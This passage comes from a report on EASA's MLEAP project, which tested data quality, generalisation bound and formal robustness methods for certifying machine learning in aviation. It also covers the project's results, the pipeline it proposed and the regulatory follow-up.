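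Speech was harder. LNE wanted to compare recordings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the inputs are similar. It tested four kinds, but none captured the meaning of what people said, so LNE could not use them to show whether the recordings covered the range of instructions that controllers give.

The collision avoidance tables are complete by definition, but they raised a different problem because some instructions appear far more often than others. Developers often have to add examples of rare cases so that a model can learn them, which makes the data less like real operations. The consortium proposes using the operational design domain to set the balance, then documenting and justifying it.

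LNE collected its findings in a selection grid that matches methods to types of data. The consortium describes this work as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An applicant can use the grid to choose and justify methods, but experts still have to judge whether the data are good enough.

### Generalisation: tight bounds where they matter least

Airbus Protect tested published generalisation bounds (13 according to one slide, 17 according to another). It calculated them before training, when they might help a developer choose a model, and again afterwards, when they might support a safety case.

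Before training, the bounds were too pessimistic to be useful for large networks, because they have to hold in the worst case. After training they were tighter, but still too loose for deep networks. They gave precise results only for small or moderately sized networks with a lot of data.

The ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers and very large tables to learn from, fit that description best. They also need a bound least, since the tables already contain every correct answer. The bounds were inconclusive for the deep networks that process photographs and radio messages, where nobody can list every possible input.

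Bounds can also mislead developers. The consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used one to choose between networks could pick the one that generalises worse.

The consortium recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, instead of relying on a single bound. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. It needs test data that resemble real operations, as does the large test set that EASA offered as a fallback in its first concept paper. There is therefore still no general method for deep networks to meet objective LM-04, which requires quantifiable generalisation guarantees.

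### The use cases missed their targets

The damage-detection models reached 41% on lightning strikes and 61.91% on dents, against a target of 95% accuracy. The consortium blamed the shortage of data, especially for lightning strikes, which had only 28 training images. It tried adding simulated images, switching to a newer version of the detection model, and fine-tuning.

It also concluded that developers had trained and scored models with technical measures that did not always match what the industry needed. An inspector, for instance, may care more about whether the system finds a dent than about how exactly it outlines the dent. Even a model that reaches 95% may be unacceptable, depending on where the remaining 5% of errors fall. The target was not entirely settled, since one slide gives it as about 90%.

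The other two use cases also fell short. The speech models were supposed to get no more than 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, noise or speaking speed. Airbus's model did very well on Airbus recordings but poorly on public ones. The consortium suspected overfitting, meaning that the model had learned quirks of its training data, which came from a few French airports. Testing on public recordings revealed the problem, which a standard generalisation bound would not have done because it relies on new inputs resembling the training data.

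For ACAS Xu, the target was perfect agreement with the tables, and the networks came close but did not reach it. The consortium tried two remedies for the uneven data: adding examples and giving rare instructions more weight in training. Neither clearly improved generalisation.

MLEAP was meant to test methods rather than build products, and the methods did help explain what was wrong with the models. But the consortium never had a model that met its full target, so it could not show that its methods would be enough to support an approval.

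### Robustness: what a formal proof covers

Numalis had the most concrete results. Its clearest example was a classifier that decides, with more than 95% accuracy, whether a small greyscale image shows a crater. Numalis wanted to know whether the classifier's answer would stay the same if each pixel could become slightly lighter or darker.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a change of one step is practically invisible. But there are far too many altered images to test them all. If each pixel can stay the same or move one step up or down, a patch of only 100 pixels has 3¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

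Formal methods can deal with all of them at once:

1. The tool represents every permitted version of an image as a single geometric shape, with one dimension for each pixel.
2. It calculates what each layer of the network does to that shape. The exact result soon becomes too complicated, so the tool replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it.
3. If the final shape lies entirely on the "crater" side or entirely on the "no crater" side, the tool has proved that every version gets the same answer.
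4. If the shape crosses the boundary, the tool has proved nothing. Some version may really change the answer, or the simpler shape may just be too big.

Numalis used two kinds of shape. Zonotopes are symmetrical and relatively cheap to compute. Polytopes can have any flat-sided convex form, so they can fit more closely, usually at a higher cost. The table gives the number of images, out of 1,312, that each method proved stable:

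| Largest change to each pixel | Zonotopes | Polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1,129 (86%) | 1,212 (92%) |
| ±2 | 72 (5%) | 157 (12%) |

At ±1, polytopes proved at least 83 images stable that zonotopes had left undecided, so some of the missing proofs were due to the method, not the model. At ±2, both methods left most images undecided. The slides describe the model as "easily unstable" but leave open whether the cause is a true vulnerability or a limitation of the formal approach. At least 157 images are stable at ±2, but up to 1,155 remain undecided, so the figures cannot settle the question. Numalis suggested comparing the results with adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that fool a model and could find real counterexamples.

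Even a successful proof is local, so it does not cover a new crater in different light. Changing every pixel independently is also a severe test. To test more realistic disturbances, Numalis modelled effects such as solar flares and radiation mathematically and increased their strength step by step. This approach is more relevant to the operational design domain, but it requires a good mathematical model of the disturbance.

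Formal methods could not handle the training algorithm, which is probably still too large for them. Numalis instead tested the algorithm's stability by retraining models on less data. In the damage-detection model, accuracy on one class of dent held up until Numalis had removed 75% of the data. Accuracy on another class stayed at around 0.1 until Numalis had removed 55%, then suddenly rose. The second result shows that a stable model can still perform poorly. Numalis considered the stability requirement, LM-11, easy to test but at high risk of being difficult to fulfil, with little research to draw on.

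For speech, Numalis changed the speed of the recordings but judged this was not enough to assess robustness. It recommended more specific disturbances and more human judgement, though it acknowledged that such tests are subjective. Overall, it advised combining formal proofs, statistical tests and expert assessment, because each covers something the others miss.

### The generic pipeline

The consortium turned its findings into a generic development pipeline, its practical version of the W-shaped process. It has six steps:

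1. Developers estimate how much data they need, check its quality, and clean, balance and divide it.
2. They choose a model that suits the data and the limits of the system, and set the acceptance criteria.
3. They train the model and evaluate it with both technical and industrial measures.
4. If it falls short, they return to the data or the design.
5. They install the model and test it in its target environment. A large drop in performance sends them back to the design.
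6. After deployment, they repeat the checks whenever the system's requirements change.

Much of the pipeline is ordinary good practice. Its main addition is to clearly separate checks before training, on the data and the theoretical bounds, from checks afterwards, on the model's behaviour. The pipeline is for supervised models that finish learning before use. The project did not fully test the fifth step because the consortium did not install any model on aircraft hardware.

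The consortium tried parts of the pipeline on pictures of clothing, augmenting the training data with copies rotated by up to 10 degrees. The resulting model performed better and kept its accuracy more reliably when the researchers removed up to about 90% of the training data. Its resistance to random noise barely improved, so augmentation can help with one of EASA's requirements without doing much for another. Performance got worse when the added images outnumbered the originals.

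### EASA's verdict

At the closing event, EASA gave its view of each task. On data, it wanted to turn the collection of methods into structured guidance for applicants on which method suits which kind of data, when to use it, and whether it can demonstrate good coverage or only reveal a lack of it. On robustness, it accepted that formal methods can be used to check a model's stability, though they do not scale well.

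EASA was least satisfied with generalisation, which it said "remains a challenge". The methods tried on simple data had not produced satisfactory bounds, and EASA wanted to investigate others. It also called generalisation a key enabler for AI systems at higher levels of criticality. MLEAP's medium-term aim was to ease the limits on safety-critical uses, but without a convincing generalisation guarantee, the project gave EASA little reason to do so for deep networks.

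EASA judged that the pipeline covers a large part of the verification work in the W-shaped process. It still had to establish whether the pipeline could extend to all the learning assurance objectives and how companies would fit it into their existing processes. EASA also planned to clarify LM-11. It kept access to the project's models, data and tools for two more years and considered sharing a few examples with the industry.

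EASA expected further research to concentrate on data and generalisation. It gave *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, a paper from the French research programme DEEL, as an example of such work by outside groups. DEEL partly overlaps with MLEAP, since the two share Airbus Protect and some models and data.

### From research to rules

EASA began using MLEAP's results long before the final report. By the time the interim report came out in May 2023, EASA had already put preliminary findings into the draft of Concept Paper Issue 2, which was open for public consultation. The first guidance to draw on MLEAP relied on the survey and early work because the consortium had not yet evaluated the methods on aviation data.

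At the closing event, EASA listed Issue 2, which it had published in March 2024, as its response to the interim report. It also set out when it expected to use the final report:

| Document | EASA's plan in July 2024 | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ARP6983 | First quarter of 2025 | Draft opened for comment in August 2025, with publication then planned for June 2026 |
| Concept Paper Issue 3 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Draft published on 3 June 2026 |
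| Rulemaking task RMT.0742 | Second quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2027 | First proposal published on 10 November 2025 |

ARP6983 is a planned industry standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. SAE, an American standards body, is writing it with EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. The draft was open for comment from 1 August until mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides, gives June 2026 as the target for publication, more than a year later than EASA had expected. EUROCAE also planned a supporting document for June 2027, according to its working group page, *WG-114*.

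Concept Paper Issue 3 is late too. EASA (2026) opened the draft for ten weeks of consultation, until 12 August, and still called it "Proposed Issue 3" on its web page on 5 December. The draft adds Level 3 applications and two techniques, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules). EASA had asked MLEAP for methods covering all three levels, but the consortium did not design its pipeline for either technique.

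RMT.0742 should turn the guidance into rules. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and "acceptable means of compliance and guidance material", according to its full title in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). MLEAP's methods would have to become acceptable means of compliance for applicants to rely on them. The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain.

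MLEAP's influence on the proposed rules is mostly indirect. When EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, it said that RMT.0742 would incorporate the paper's guidance, which already included MLEAP's first findings, into a framework of generic rules. EASA's online summary of the proposal does not mention MLEAP. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) described MLEAP's three topics as "central to making AI assurance practicable for aviation". The paper listed the project alongside NPA 2025-07 but did not identify any MLEAP method adopted in the proposed rules.
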